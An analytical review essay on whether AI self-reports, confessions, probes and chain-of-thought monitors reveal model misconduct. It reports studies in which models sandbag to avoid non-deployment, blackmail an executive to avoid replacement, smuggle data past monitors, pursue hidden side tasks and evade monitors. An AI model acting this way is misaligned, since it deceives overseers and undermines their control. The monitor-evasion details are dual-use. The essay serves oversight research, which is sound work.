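*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) tests whether agents act more steadily when they exchange messages that don't affect payoffs. Pairs of small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, played 19,200 ten-round matches across four games. The games ranged from the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other, to Harmony, where cooperating is best for each player whatever the other does. In half the matches, each agent sent the other one non-binding sentence before every round.

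Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Across 96 combinations of model, game and framing, messages made play significantly steadier in 71 and less steady in five. Agents that could talk also cooperated more and earned more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the share of cooperative actions rose from 59% to 82%.

One strategic explanation for this is that the agents used their messages to coordinate, which the theory permits in a repeated game, but two details weaken it. Without messages, two of the four models just alternated between the actions. In 591 of 600 Harmony games, both agents running Qwen 2.5 switched actions after every round, although one action was always better. These agents weren't choosing actions to increase their payoffs, so it is hard to believe they chose messages for that purpose.

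Lorè and colleagues also replayed recorded games with altered messages. For Falcon 3, a few unrelated sentences about the colour of the sky and grass reduced expected switching by 4.8 percentage points, about as much as the partner's real message did (4.4 points). For Qwen, the real message reduced it by 12.9 points and the unrelated sentences by 7.4. So some of the benefit of talking came from having any text there at all. The study didn't measure whether the messages were true, so it provides little evidence about self-reports from larger models.

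### Telling a model that someone is watching

The theory also predicts that a sender will write differently once it knows that someone can check its account. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested a simple version of this prediction on 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each multiple-choice question contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a user who is usually correct believed that answer. Mehta measured how often the model mentioned the hint while working through the question. In one condition, the prompt also said that researchers were monitoring the model's reasoning and asked the model to report that reasoning accurately.

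The notice had very little effect on how often models mentioned the hint. They mentioned it in 20.7% of 1,908 trials without the notice and in 21.8% of 1,911 trials with it. If the trials are independent, those counts are compatible with anything from a fall of 1.4 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. The rate rose from 7% to 15% for Claude Opus 4 and fell from 2% to 0.5% for GPT-5.2.

Models reported hints much more often when asked directly. When Mehta asked afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, they said yes in about 99% of cases. Mehta takes this as evidence that the models had deliberately left the hints out, which goes too far because the original question was still in the conversation and the models could have found the hint on a second look. Instructing models in advance to report hints raised the rate to 100%, but they also appeared to report hints in 68% of control trials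 that contained none. Some of those false alarms may come from the scoring, which searched for words such as "hint" and could have counted a statement that there were no hints as a report of one.

These results show that merely announcing a monitor is a poor way to get fuller reports. They don't refute the strategic account, because the models had nothing to gain by hiding a hint and nothing to lose if a monitor noticed. It is also unclear what the models in the comparison condition assumed about monitoring, since their prompt didn't mention it. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) addresses this by assuring one group of agents that nobody is observing them. It tells a second group that university researchers are observing them, and tells a third the same without naming an institution. A further condition replaces the human observers with an AI monitor.

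A model may also work out that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Prompts that set out payoffs and probabilities make this easy to work out. Evaluation awareness could distort the results of all these studies in either direction. A model that recognised an honesty test might behave better than it would in ordinary work, while one that recognised a textbook game might bluff because players in such games do.

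### What each side can infer

One reason to expect models to act strategically is that models misled when a payoff rewarded it, and at least one changed how it misled when the checks changed. This took no further training. A coding agent might do the same if it could infer from its instructions what its overseer rewards and what she can check.

A sceptic can reply that these models were doing what their prompts asked. In the Crawford-Sobel game, the prompt gave the models a bias but didn't tell them how to use it, and they revealed nearly everything the theory expects a sender to hide. An agent's bias in real work would come from training, and a tendency to overstate doesn't have to be strategic. The model in the confidence game was overconfident before the game gave it any incentive to be, and the false claims that Yang and colleagues found in coding agents' work reports included honest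 errors. Neither finding shows that a model would adjust its claims to suit the overseer's other evidence.

This weakens the crowding-out argument most, because that argument requires the agent to anticipate the overseer's corrections. A model that always announces the state plus its bias has no reason to become vaguer when a monitor is added, so the overseer can only gain by adding one. The deterrence argument requires less of the model, which only has to avoid claims that a check is likely to contradict. The argument about aligned stories doesn't require a strategic sender if the same habits shape everything the model writes.

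### An experiment that varies the monitor

None of these studies varies a monitor that only corrects the overseer's estimate, which is what a test of crowding out requires. A suitable experiment could give coding agents tasks with hidden tests, so that the researchers know how much of each job is right. It would assign each job at random to one of four conditions:

- the overseer sees only the agent's report, and the agent knows this;
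- she also sees a noisy score of the work and uses it to correct her estimate;
- she sees the same score and penalises reports that it contradicts;
- she sees the score, but the agent doesn't know that it exists.

The overseer would have to learn from earlier rounds how to interpret the reports, so that exaggeration could work for a while and then stop working. The researchers would measure how much information each report carries about the true result, and how much it adds to the score. Counting false statements wouldn't be enough, since Grok replaced fabrications with omissions.

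The crowding-out model predicts that a strategic agent's report will become uninformative if the score is accurate enough and no penalty is attached. An agent that adds a fixed amount to the truth would report the same figures in all four conditions. An agent that responds only to the risk of punishment would change its reports only in the third condition.

Prompting alone might miss an effect that training produces, so the researchers could also train copies of one model under each condition, rewarding each copy for how much of its work the overseer accepts. No prompt would need to mention a bias or a payoff. If the copies trained with a correcting score wrote less informative reports than those trained without one, that would be much stronger evidence of crowding out than any model's performance in a game described in its prompt.

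## Whether reports trained for honesty add information to the other channels

A developer can also train the model to report accurately by rewarding accurate reports, whether or not the overseer accepts the work. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early version of this training, tried on GPT-5 Thinking. An overseer who already reads the model's chain of thought benefits from a more accurate report only if it contains information that the chain of thought doesn't.

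After the model answers, a system message prompts it for a confession. The model lists every explicit and implicit instruction that its answer should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A second model, the judge, scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score never affects the reward for the answer, so the model isn't penalised for admitting to cheating. Scoring the confession doesn't require knowing whether the model really complied, so developers can add confessions to any training task.

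OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke cheating, hallucination and other misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, including those without misbehaviour, so if the model misbehaved in a quarter of them, it would have failed to confess to about 18% of its misbehaviour.

### Why admitting a fault might be the easy option

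Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that a model could fool the confession judge, but they argue that telling the truth is usually an easier way to earn the reward. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest attempt passes the tests only 10% of the time, while a cheat fools the task judge 50% of the time. The model then earns more reward by cheating. When it has to confess, a false denial might also fool the confession judge 50% of the time, but that judge only has to verify a true admission more than 50% of the time for honesty to earn more reward.

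They give two reasons to expect a high rate of verification. A model that cheated deliberately can show how it did so, and a judge can check one named fault more easily than search a whole answer for faults. More blatant cheating should be easier to prove.

For training to favour admissions, however, they must score higher than the best denial the model can find. If a rare kind of denial fools the judge almost every time, training can favour it instead, just as Cundy and Gleave's on-policy training favoured the lies their detector missed.

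The argument also works best for faults that leave evidence. A model that hard-coded a test answer can point to the line of code, but one that chose a design because of a hidden aim has no comparable evidence, and a judge may find an innocent explanation as convincing as the true one.

In a before-and-after comparison by Barak and colleagues, honesty training generally made the model more likely to name its misbehaviour as a failure instead of saying that it was unsure. The exception was a test of sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, in which the model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. Its confessions on this test appeared to get worse after training, mostly because it admitted giving wrong answers without saying that it did so to stay under the limit. An overseer needs that reason to understand the model's aims.

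### A judge that could not count

OpenAI also tested the argument with a judge that was easy to fool. The model had to write text with a set number of words in each sentence, such as alternating between 12 and 18. The judge, a weaker model that was bad at counting, graded both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences regardless of their real length, and the judge became worse at spotting failed answers. Over the same period, the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every failure.

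Barak and colleagues report that the confessions were highly accurate when the model had met the word counts, as well as when it had missed them. A model that confessed to failure every time would score equally well on the failed answers, but it would be wrong about the others.

This is some evidence against the worry that a weak judge will teach a model to write false confessions. But the task suits confessions unusually well, because the fault is easy to state and then easy to check. OpenAI also did not run the same task training without confession training, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding confessions.

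A small independent replication with Qwen3-8B, an open model, also found that confessions became more honest with training. It scored the confessions with a word-counting program, so it didn't test whether a weak judge is good enough. The confessions stayed honest under prompts that described a demanding reviewer or said that failed answers would count against the model. But when a prompt ordered the model to claim full compliance, honest admissions fell to about 3%. In models without confession training, most false claims disappeared when the prompt made them number every word before confessing, which suggests that those models had failed to check their work rather than hidden what they knew.

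### Correcting lies or creating an honest channel

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, doubts that OpenAI's results show an increase in honesty. He says honesty training might correct dishonesty by finding situations in which the model would have lied and training it to tell the truth there. Or it might create an honest-only channel, a marked kind of output that stays truthful even when the model's ordinary answers mislead. He sees a reason for optimism about the second idea in reasoning traces, where models often write openly about cheating and training hasn't rewarded concealment.

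Marks draws mainly on *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. The researchers studied five settings in which Claude models gave false answers. Two used an ordinary Claude model under pressure. In one, the model answered multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user revealed a harmful purpose. The other three used models trained to lie or to hide an ability, including one that followed instructions written in a simple cipher but denied knowing what the instructions were.

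The honesty training used unrelated examples in which a model with harmful instructions admits to them or to an earlier lie. It raised the average honesty rate across the five settings from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that called for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Training on unrelated data such as code had much less effect, so the improvement didn't come only from the models losing the ability to lie. Results were weakest for a model trained to pursue a hidden goal, the setting closest to an audit of a model's aims. That model answered honestly about its goal 36% of the time with honesty training, compared with 10% with prompting.

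Wang and colleagues also tried to create an honest-only channel. They trained models to answer some questions inside special tags, and every tagged answer in the training data was honest. The format did no better than general honesty training, and the models still sometimes lied inside the tags. The researchers tried without success to separate the two kinds of output more sharply, by giving the tagged text an odd style or by training the ordinary assistant to lie about the same questions.

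Marks adds that training corrects dishonesty only where the model would otherwise have been dishonest. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) provides the clearest evidence. Li, Phuong and Tan trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, wrongly half the time, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave it tasks with a secret second objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective confidential. Before training, it always denied having a secret objective. After training, it almost always admitted to one, and it falsely admitted to one in at most 1% of the cases where it had none.

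The effect largely disappeared when Li and colleagues supplied the wrong answers themselves and trained the model only on the admissions. The model revealed no details of its secret objective in any of the four tasks. GPT-4.1 already reported correctly 99% of the time whether such answers were right, so it had almost no dishonesty to correct. Training it to give wrong answers, without any admissions, reduced that figure to 72%. The full method seems to work by making the model somewhat dishonest and then correcting that.

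In another version, the questions were so hard that the model consistently believed a wrong answer. Training it to admit what was true had little effect on its honesty about secret objectives, but training it to say what it believed had a much larger effect, even though those statements were false.

The full method also reduced how often the model followed a system instruction over a conflicting user request, from 72% to 61%. The order to keep the objective secret was a system instruction, so some of the admissions may reflect disobedience. Li and colleagues think this contributed but was probably not the main cause.

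Marks applies the same condition to OpenAI's experiment. Nothing in the training tasks specifically encouraged false confessions, and GPT-5 Thinking already confessed fairly well without special training. When OpenAI examined the trained model's missed confessions, it found confusion and ambiguity but no intentional omissions. Marks asked about the model before this training, and Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that it had made no intentional omissions either. If so, the test may have contained no lies to correct. Marks thinks the training probably made the confessions more thorough and competent, which is useful but different from making them more honest.

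### The replies from OpenAI

Marks had suggested that the model might just have learned to satisfy the judge used in training. Wu replied that the final tests used a different judge, which checked for one specific kind of misbehaviour in each test, and Marks withdrew the suggestion. Wu acknowledged a subtler problem, that the training judge tended to favour longer confessions, which give the test judge more sentences to count as an admission. False admissions rose slightly on some of the tests, as this explanation predicts.

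Wu also cited the word-count experiment as a case where dishonesty arises without anyone planting it, since a model that learns to trick a judge might also hide the trick. Marks answered that he had not seen models become more secretive about cheats as they learned them. He weakly expected confessions to improve during that training even without a reward for honesty. Boaz Barak, who also worked on confessions, expected them to stay about as accurate as at the start. The missing comparison run would settle this, but Barak said it was technically awkward to do.

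Barak agreed that his team had not chosen tests that give a model a reason to lie in its confession. He still thought the results challenged Marks's pessimism about honest-only channels, and he would rather test the method by scaling it up than by making a model lie and then training it to stop. Marks wanted two further experiments. One would use a setting in which an untrained model confesses dishonestly. The other would ask for the confession as an ordinary follow-up question, to test whether the special format matters.

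Wu argued that, for most purposes, trying harder to find the right answer is close to being more honest. This is fair with respect to added information, because an overseer benefits from learning of a fault whether the model was candid or merely careful. But carefulness gives her no reason to expect the model's confessions to stay accurate once it can gain by hiding a fault. OpenAI's results so far are better evidence about faults a model has overlooked than about faults it would hide.

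### Whether the model knew, and whether it did anything

Experiments with models trained to lie have a different weakness, which is that it is often unclear whether the models are lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the claim, or repeat it automatically. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of openly available models trained to lie. In most of them, they found only limited evidence that the models believed the opposite of what they said. They built 13 new models whose beliefs they could verify from the chain of thought.

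Marks, Nanda and their co-authors (2026) study lies that were not created for an experiment. They use Qwen3 models, which a Chinese developer trained to censor politically sensitive subjects. The models often make false statements about the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which indicates that they know the facts. A method for getting honest answers from them would therefore be less open to the objection that nobody knows what the models believe.

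A detailed confession can also be false. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), researchers trained "student" models on the outputs of models with implanted misbehaviour, and a control student on the outputs of a harmless model. They then asked the students about their goals. The control student gave a specific, sinister-sounding confession that matched nothing that had been implanted, and its details depended largely on how the question was worded. The other students' confession rates also varied widely with the question. An overseer should therefore ask a model known to be harmless the same questions, and look for evidence of whatever the suspect model admits.

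### The confession beside the chain of thought

Barak and colleagues made a first attempt to compare confessions with the chain of thought. They gave a monitor the chain of thought, the confession or both, and scored it on OpenAI's monitorability measure, which reflects how well a monitor detects properties of the model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought, but in some cases the confession improved its score.

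Part of the reason is that many of these tests check whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer. In a confession, the model reports which instructions it broke, so it may not mention an influence that didn't lead it to break any. Barak and his co-authors expect tests of cheating to give a fairer comparison. They also note that a confession covers only the questions in its fixed format, while a trace can reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

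Confessions have an advantage when the chain of thought contains little information. OpenAI found that they remained effective even when the model answered without one. While confessing, the model can still draw on the internal activations from its original answer, including anything it didn't put into words, which an outside monitor that reads only text can't do. Barak and his co-authors have not yet tested how much this access helps, for instance by having a model write a confession for another model's answer.

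Separate scores don't measure added information directly, but they do set a minimum. Let T be the truth, R the confession and C the trace. Since reading both channels can't leave an ideal reader knowing less than reading the confession alone,

I(T; R | C) = I(T; R, C) − I(T; C) ≥ I(T; R) − I(T; C)

If the confession alone is more informative than the trace, it must add at least the difference to what the trace provides. If it is less informative, this comparison doesn't show whether it adds anything, because the confession might reveal the faults that the trace leaves out or only ones that the trace already shows.

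Wang and colleagues made a related comparison with the roles reversed, measuring how much a reasoning trace helps an outside model that already has the answer decide whether it is a lie. They scored the outside model by the chance that it ranks a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest answer. The trace raised this from 0.95 to 0.96 in one setting, from 0.80 to 0.84 in another and from 0.64 to 0.66 in a third. In these settings, an overseer with only the answer and the trace could still have learned a lot from an honest report.

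Asking models about their own statements worked fairly well. Across the five settings, models that judged quoted transcripts of their own answers scored 0.82 on average, or 0.88 after honesty training and with a suitable prompt. Training a model to tell a particular lie did not reliably train it to defend that lie in a different context.

### An honest reviewer in a separate adapter

Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026), in *Split Personality Training*, put the honest reporter in a separate set of weights called an adapter, which an overseer can switch on and off. The adapter stays off until the model has answered. The overseer then turns it on and adds a short text calling for an honest review. The model, now in its "honest persona", reviews the answer and ends with a pass or a fail. Because the adapter plays no part in writing the answer, developers can make the reviewer as suspicious as they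 like without changing how the model answers.

The training examples had to teach the persona to report information the model had, beyond what an outsider could guess from the answer. The researchers therefore gave a model the same task under two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misbehaviour such as flattery. A stronger model, which was given the instructions behind each answer, wrote the reviews. Filtering left 28,321 examples from six models.

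For the main test, Dietz and colleagues used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented quirks in a reward model, such as a preference for mentioning a country's population where it is irrelevant. Those researchers had also trained it to deny doing so. Because the quirks are invented, a reviewer who doesn't know about them has little basis for detecting the exploits. Half of the answers in the test exploited a quirk and half were clean. The last column of the table below is calculated from the two detection rates and is not from the paper.

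| Reviewer | Exploits flagged | Clean answers passed | Bits in the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself, adapter off | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 0.23 |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 0.76 |
| Honest persona reading the original activations | 96.6% | 78.0% | 0.49 |

By the inequality above, the honest persona's verdict adds at least half a bit of information to the outside reviewer's, out of a possible one bit. The self-report therefore contains information that a second model lacks. A reviewer told about the quirks would narrow the gap, since many of the quirks are visible in the text.

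The persona also did better than linear probes on a smaller model, Qwen3-14B. It was right 93.9% of the time on kinds of misbehaviour that appeared in training, compared with 88.2% for the probes, and 90.6% of the time on new kinds, compared with 81.0%. These figures don't show whether the persona caught the cases that the probes missed. The persona was bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training covered them, perhaps because a model that invents a figure doesn't represent it as false.

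The results support the honest-only channel that Marks hoped for less than they first seem to. In the most accurate version, the adapter is also on while the model rereads the answer, so the internal states differ slightly from those that produced it. This is close to asking a copy of the model with honesty training to review the transcript. The version that keeps the adapter off until the review begins, and so gives the persona the original states, was less accurate. The honesty training may therefore matter more than the separation. Each version had only one training run, and Dietz and his co-authors report the best of two to four wordings of the request for each.

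A hostile user can also corrupt the honest persona that acts as reviewer. The persona never gave a false pass in 30 attempts to make the main model produce harmful content. When the attacker targeted the persona itself, a general request for review failed after about four attempts on average. Adding the words "I note I am being jailbroken" to the request protected one model through 50 attempts but did not help another.

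### Agents that flag themselves

A confession comes after the work is finished, which may be too late if the agent has already leaked a file. In 2026, researchers trained agents to flag their own misconduct as it happened. They gave each agent a tool called report_scheming and built 45 artificial environments in which the agent had a hidden instruction to pursue a harmful side task. A labeller who knew about the side task inserted a call to the tool beside every action that furthered it. About 400 pairs of sessions were enough to train each model.

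The researchers tested the agents in 15 new environments, including writing code with a concealed weakness and administering a computer system. They measured how often an attack succeeded without being detected.

| Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 56% | 6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 9% |

This experiment measured added information more directly than the others. With a false alarm rate of 5% on honest sessions, a GPT-4.1 monitor missed 38% to 46% of the attacks that the agents themselves flagged. Self-flagging also beat monitors that could read the agent's private reasoning, and it produced almost no false alarms. Its advantage was greatest for actions that look normal individually, such as booking expensive flights to favour one airline. When the misconduct was obvious from a single action, such as downloading malware, the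 monitor did as well or better.

The agents' misconduct came from their instructions, which an overseer could usually read for herself, so the researchers also tested agents without such instructions. In one scenario, an agent managing a company's email learned that an executive wanted to replace it and found evidence that he was having an affair. Some agents blackmailed him to avoid being replaced, and those trained to use the reporting tool tended to report the blackmail as they carried it out. Giving agents the tool without this training sometimes made harmful actions more common, possibly because the tool's description mentioned scheming.

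These agents learned to flag misconduct by imitating examples, so the behavior doesn't depend on a reward for honesty, but later training could remove it. If an overseer stops every session in which an agent flags itself, and training rewards finished sessions, an agent that flags itself misses the reward. Confessions are vulnerable in the same way when developers use them to decide which models to keep.

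The researchers also used GPT-5 to rewrite the agents' instructions repeatedly until the agents got past each safeguard. Describing the side task as routine compliance work made agents less likely to flag it, and spreading the harmful actions among many harmless ones got them past the monitor. Neither safeguard alone caught every attack. Using both left the fewest undetected, because instructions that defeated one tended not to defeat the other.

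## How far reasoning traces, probes and second models fail independently

Combining self-flagging with a monitor helped because the two tended to miss different attacks. If they had missed the same ones, the second safeguard would have added nothing. Suppose two channels each miss 20% of lies. If their misses are independent, 4% of lies escape both (0.2 × 0.2), and if their misses coincide, 20% do. When the misses have a correlation of r, the joint miss rate is

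0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.04 + 0.16r

so it is 12% at r = 0.5. The table applies this to a claim that neither channel flags. It assumes that 80% of claims are true, that each channel wrongly flags 5% of true claims, and that these false alarms have the same correlation as the misses.

| Correlation r | Lies that both channels miss | Share of the first channel's misses that the second catches | Chance that an unflagged claim is false |
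|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% | 3.1% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 20% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 5.0% |

An overseer who assumes independence when r is 0.5 will underestimate by a factor of nearly three the chance that an unflagged claim is false.

Misses can be correlated because some lies are hard for every channel to detect. For example, if one lie in nine escapes every channel and each channel independently misses 10% of the rest, the correlation between two channels' misses is 0.5. Adding a third channel of the same kind would lower the share of lies that all channels miss only from 12% to 11.2%, and adding more could not bring it below 11.1%. If each channel still missed 20% of lies overall but all misses were independent, a third channel would lower that share from 4% to 0.8%. An overseer therefore needs to know which lies are hard to detect,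 as well as how often each channel fails.

### What a reasoning trace can miss

In December 2025, OpenAI published 13 evaluations, covering 24 environments, of how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from its chain of thought. They are of three kinds:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's environment, such as adding a hint, and test whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
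- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used.
- Outcome-property evaluations test whether the monitor can predict something measurable about the output, such as whether code games its tests.

The main score is g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses this score and defines it as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate (the share of innocent cases the monitor doesn't flag). A monitor that catches 80% of cheats and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half of all runs at random scores 0.25.

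In almost every setting, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, though OpenAI's announcement doesn't quantify the gain. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model given more time to reason could nearly match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, but this took extra computing. The chain of thought was much less useful in one test of sycophancy, the tendency to put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy.

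OpenAI also asked models a follow-up question after they had answered, such as whether they had done "something sketchy". The monitor improved more when it read the reasoning that the model wrote before replying than when it read only the reply. OpenAI concluded that the models were not forthcoming in these self-reports but revealed more in their reasoning.

Separate scores for reasoning and actions show how many cases each monitor misses, but not whether they miss the same ones. A strong link between a trace and an output also doesn't guarantee that the trace will expose a lie. Anwar and colleagues prove that such a link is necessary but not sufficient for the trace to help a monitor. Suppose a trace always shows which of two sorting methods a program will use, and the program hard-codes a test result half the time whichever method it uses. The trace then carries one bit of information about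 the program, but no information about whether it hard-codes the result.

So a monitor may learn nothing about misconduct even from a trace that the model needs for its task and therefore can't easily fake. The link can also exist because the trace only justifies an answer the model had already settled on.

*Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor of about 2 billion parameters that compares a model's statements with its reasoning trace. One model tried to sell a used car to another and was instructed not to reveal that the transmission was failing and might need a $6,000 replacement. The monitor read the seller's reasoning alongside each message and warned the buyer when it detected concealment. In one pairing of buyer and seller, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from about 8% to 41% with the monitor.

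Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of the monitor's alerts by hand and judged 50 correct, or 83%. They didn't check the messages that the monitor let through, so its miss rate is unknown, which makes it hard to compare sellers. The monitor raised 179 alerts in 100 negotiations against the smallest seller and between 83 and 108 against a much larger one. The larger model may have lied less or concealed its lies better. Part of the difference comes from false alarms, since 65% of the checked alerts about the smallest seller were correct, compared with 90% for the larger one. At those rates, about 116 of all the alerts about the smallest seller would be correct, compared with 75 to 97 for the larger one.

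Telling the seller about the monitor did not deter it. Alerts went from 103 to 109, which could be chance. But the seller had been instructed to conceal the fault, so the result doesn't show how a model free to choose would respond. Buyers made poor use of the warnings, and many still paid well over a fair price.

### Probes on unfamiliar lies

A probe might catch a lie that leaves no sign in the trace, provided it works on lies unlike its training examples. Early probes often didn't. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a baseline probe scored 0.374 on the known-facts part of MASK, a lying benchmark. The score measures how well a detector ranks lies above honest answers, and guessing would have scored 0.5. The probe also sometimes flagged completely honest answers.

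*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutral pairs of honest and deceptive examples failed after trivial style changes. Adding training examples in four styles was enough to make them work on new styles. But the probes detected that a model had been instructed to deceive, whether or not it succeeded. Such a probe could largely duplicate a second model that reads the prompt, and it might miss lies the model was not instructed to tell.

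In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) obtained much better results by training larger probes on 163,016 varied transcripts. They tested the probes on coding agents, some of which were instructed to carry out a hidden side task. After each action, their software inserted a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and supplied the answer itself. The probe compared the model's activations after "Yes" with those after "No". The agent therefore did not control the wording of the report that the probe tested.

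| Test environments | Best probe | Best text monitor that saw only actions |
|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| BashArena | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These scores measure the same thing as the 0.374 above. The text monitors in the comparison had no access to the agents' reasoning, so the results don't show that probes do better than trace monitors. Two detectors with nearly equal scores could make the same mistakes or entirely different ones.

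Another experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues gives better evidence that a probe can catch lies that a text monitor misses. Two models denied having the same hidden goal. One had acquired the goal in training and was lying, while the other was telling the truth. The researchers removed the reasoning from the transcripts so that both had the same structure and a reader could not tell the models apart from the text. The probe caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. Cooney and colleagues had earlier found probes ineffective in this setting.

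If lies were rare, say one denial in a hundred, a 3% false alarm rate would mean that only about 24% of the probe's flags were correct. The experimenters had also implanted the hidden goal, and a model that acquired one by itself might represent it differently. These probes are not designed to detect statements that are true but misleading, so an agent that leaves a fault out of both its report and its reasoning trace could pass both a probe and a monitor that compares the two.

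### Second models and shared evidence

A second model can miss a lie either because the text it reads contains no sign of the lie or because it fails to recognise the sign. Choosing a reviewer from another developer can help only with the second problem. Suppose 15% of lies leave no sign in the session record, and each of two reviewers misses a further 5% through its own errors. Even if the reviewers come from different developers and those errors are completely independent, together they miss 15.3% of lies, and the correlation between their misses is about 0.7.

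In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, a much stronger monitor barely improved on a weaker one, which suggests that missing evidence can be the main problem. Much less is known about shared errors of judgement. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probes with two text monitors, one a model from a different developer and the other the agent's own model reviewing its actions. Both scored below the best probes, but the scores don't show whether the two monitors failed on the same actions. It is still unclear how much more independent a monitor from another model family is.

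There are theoretical reasons to monitor a model with a copy of itself, and others to use a different model. Anwar and colleagues show that a model has an advantage in reading its own traces because it can predict exactly how its outputs follow from them. They cite a study in which a model trained to hide meaning in its traces was best monitored by itself. But a copy can still misjudge the output it predicts, and Anwar and colleagues expect this to be the main kind of error in current models. A copy may also share the bias that led the model to lie. An overseer who can use two reviewers might therefore choose one from the agent's own family and one from another.

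Some errors could mislead reviewers from any model family. A trace that presents a cheat as a sensible engineering choice may persuade a reader even if the model that wrote it wasn't trying to deceive. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list this kind of rationalisation among the things a monitor must withstand.

### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

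OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is substantially less monitorable than that of earlier models. OpenAI used its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as the monitor in its standard evaluations, so the results reflect the judgement of a model from the same developer. The monitor generally did worse on Astra than on Sol when it could read only the reasoning, or both the reasoning and the actions, but it did better on Astra when it could read only the actions.

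Most of the fall came from shorter traces, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed and were sometimes empty. The gap mostly closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length. It remained in two sets of tests, where Astra gave seemingly independent reasons for answers that the experimenters had influenced.

The improvement from watching actions is partly misleading. In one test, both models smuggled out the same confidential figures by hiding them in their work. Sol used places such as acrostics and image data, while Astra was easier to catch because it used conspicuous coded comments.

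Astra can also do more than Sol without written reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that, in this condition, Astra can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), an industry statement on trace monitoring, had warned in January that reading traces would fail to catch harms that need no complex reasoning. As models improve, more tasks fall into that category.

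Astra also has more control than Sol over what it writes in its reasoning. When given instructions about form or content, such as avoiding certain words, Astra complied in 60.9% of traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens (roughly, short words or pieces of words), compared with 16.1% for Sol.

OpenAI then tested whether Astra could evade monitors. In some tests, Astra attacked a planted target or sabotaged a reconstruction of OpenAI's own systems, and in others it deliberately underperformed.

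| What OpenAI told Astra to do | Monitor that read the reasoning | Monitor that read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Attack a planted target | caught every attack | caught every attack |
| The same, with a notice that a monitor reads its reasoning | caught substantially fewer | caught every attack |
| Sabotage OpenAI's systems and hide it | missed some cases | missed almost none |
| Sandbag on multiple-choice questions and evade detection | caught under 11% | caught almost none |
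| Sandbag on coding tasks and evade detection | caught none | caught 2.1% |

The share of cases that escape two monitors cannot be higher than the lower of their two miss rates, or lower than the sum of those rates minus 100%. In the attacks on the planted target, the second monitor missed nothing, so nothing escaped both. If both monitors judged the same runs in the sandbagging tests, at least about 89% of the multiple-choice cases and 98% of the coding cases escaped both.

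The difference arises because an attack leaves a record in the agent's actions, while a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake unless the reasoning explains it. When Astra keeps the explanation out of its reasoning, both monitors lose the same evidence. An agent's claim that "I did my best" is therefore much harder to check than its claim that it stayed within its permissions. The monitor that read everything in the sandbagging tests was the first layer of a general system, and a specialised one might do better. Even so, OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch covert sandbagging reliably.

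Sabotage also sometimes went undetected when a monitor read everything. In one case, Astra sent a request to an unmonitored model and presented this as a permitted test within genuine benchmark work. The specialised monitor saw the whole session and did not flag it.

The planted-target test is also evidence about whether models respond strategically to being watched. Mehta found that a monitoring notice hardly changed what models wrote, but those models had nothing to hide. Astra had been told to attack, and the notice alone made it write much less reasoning, with none at all in some successful attacks. In the multiple-choice sandbagging test, a similar notice made no clear difference until OpenAI also told Astra to evade detection.

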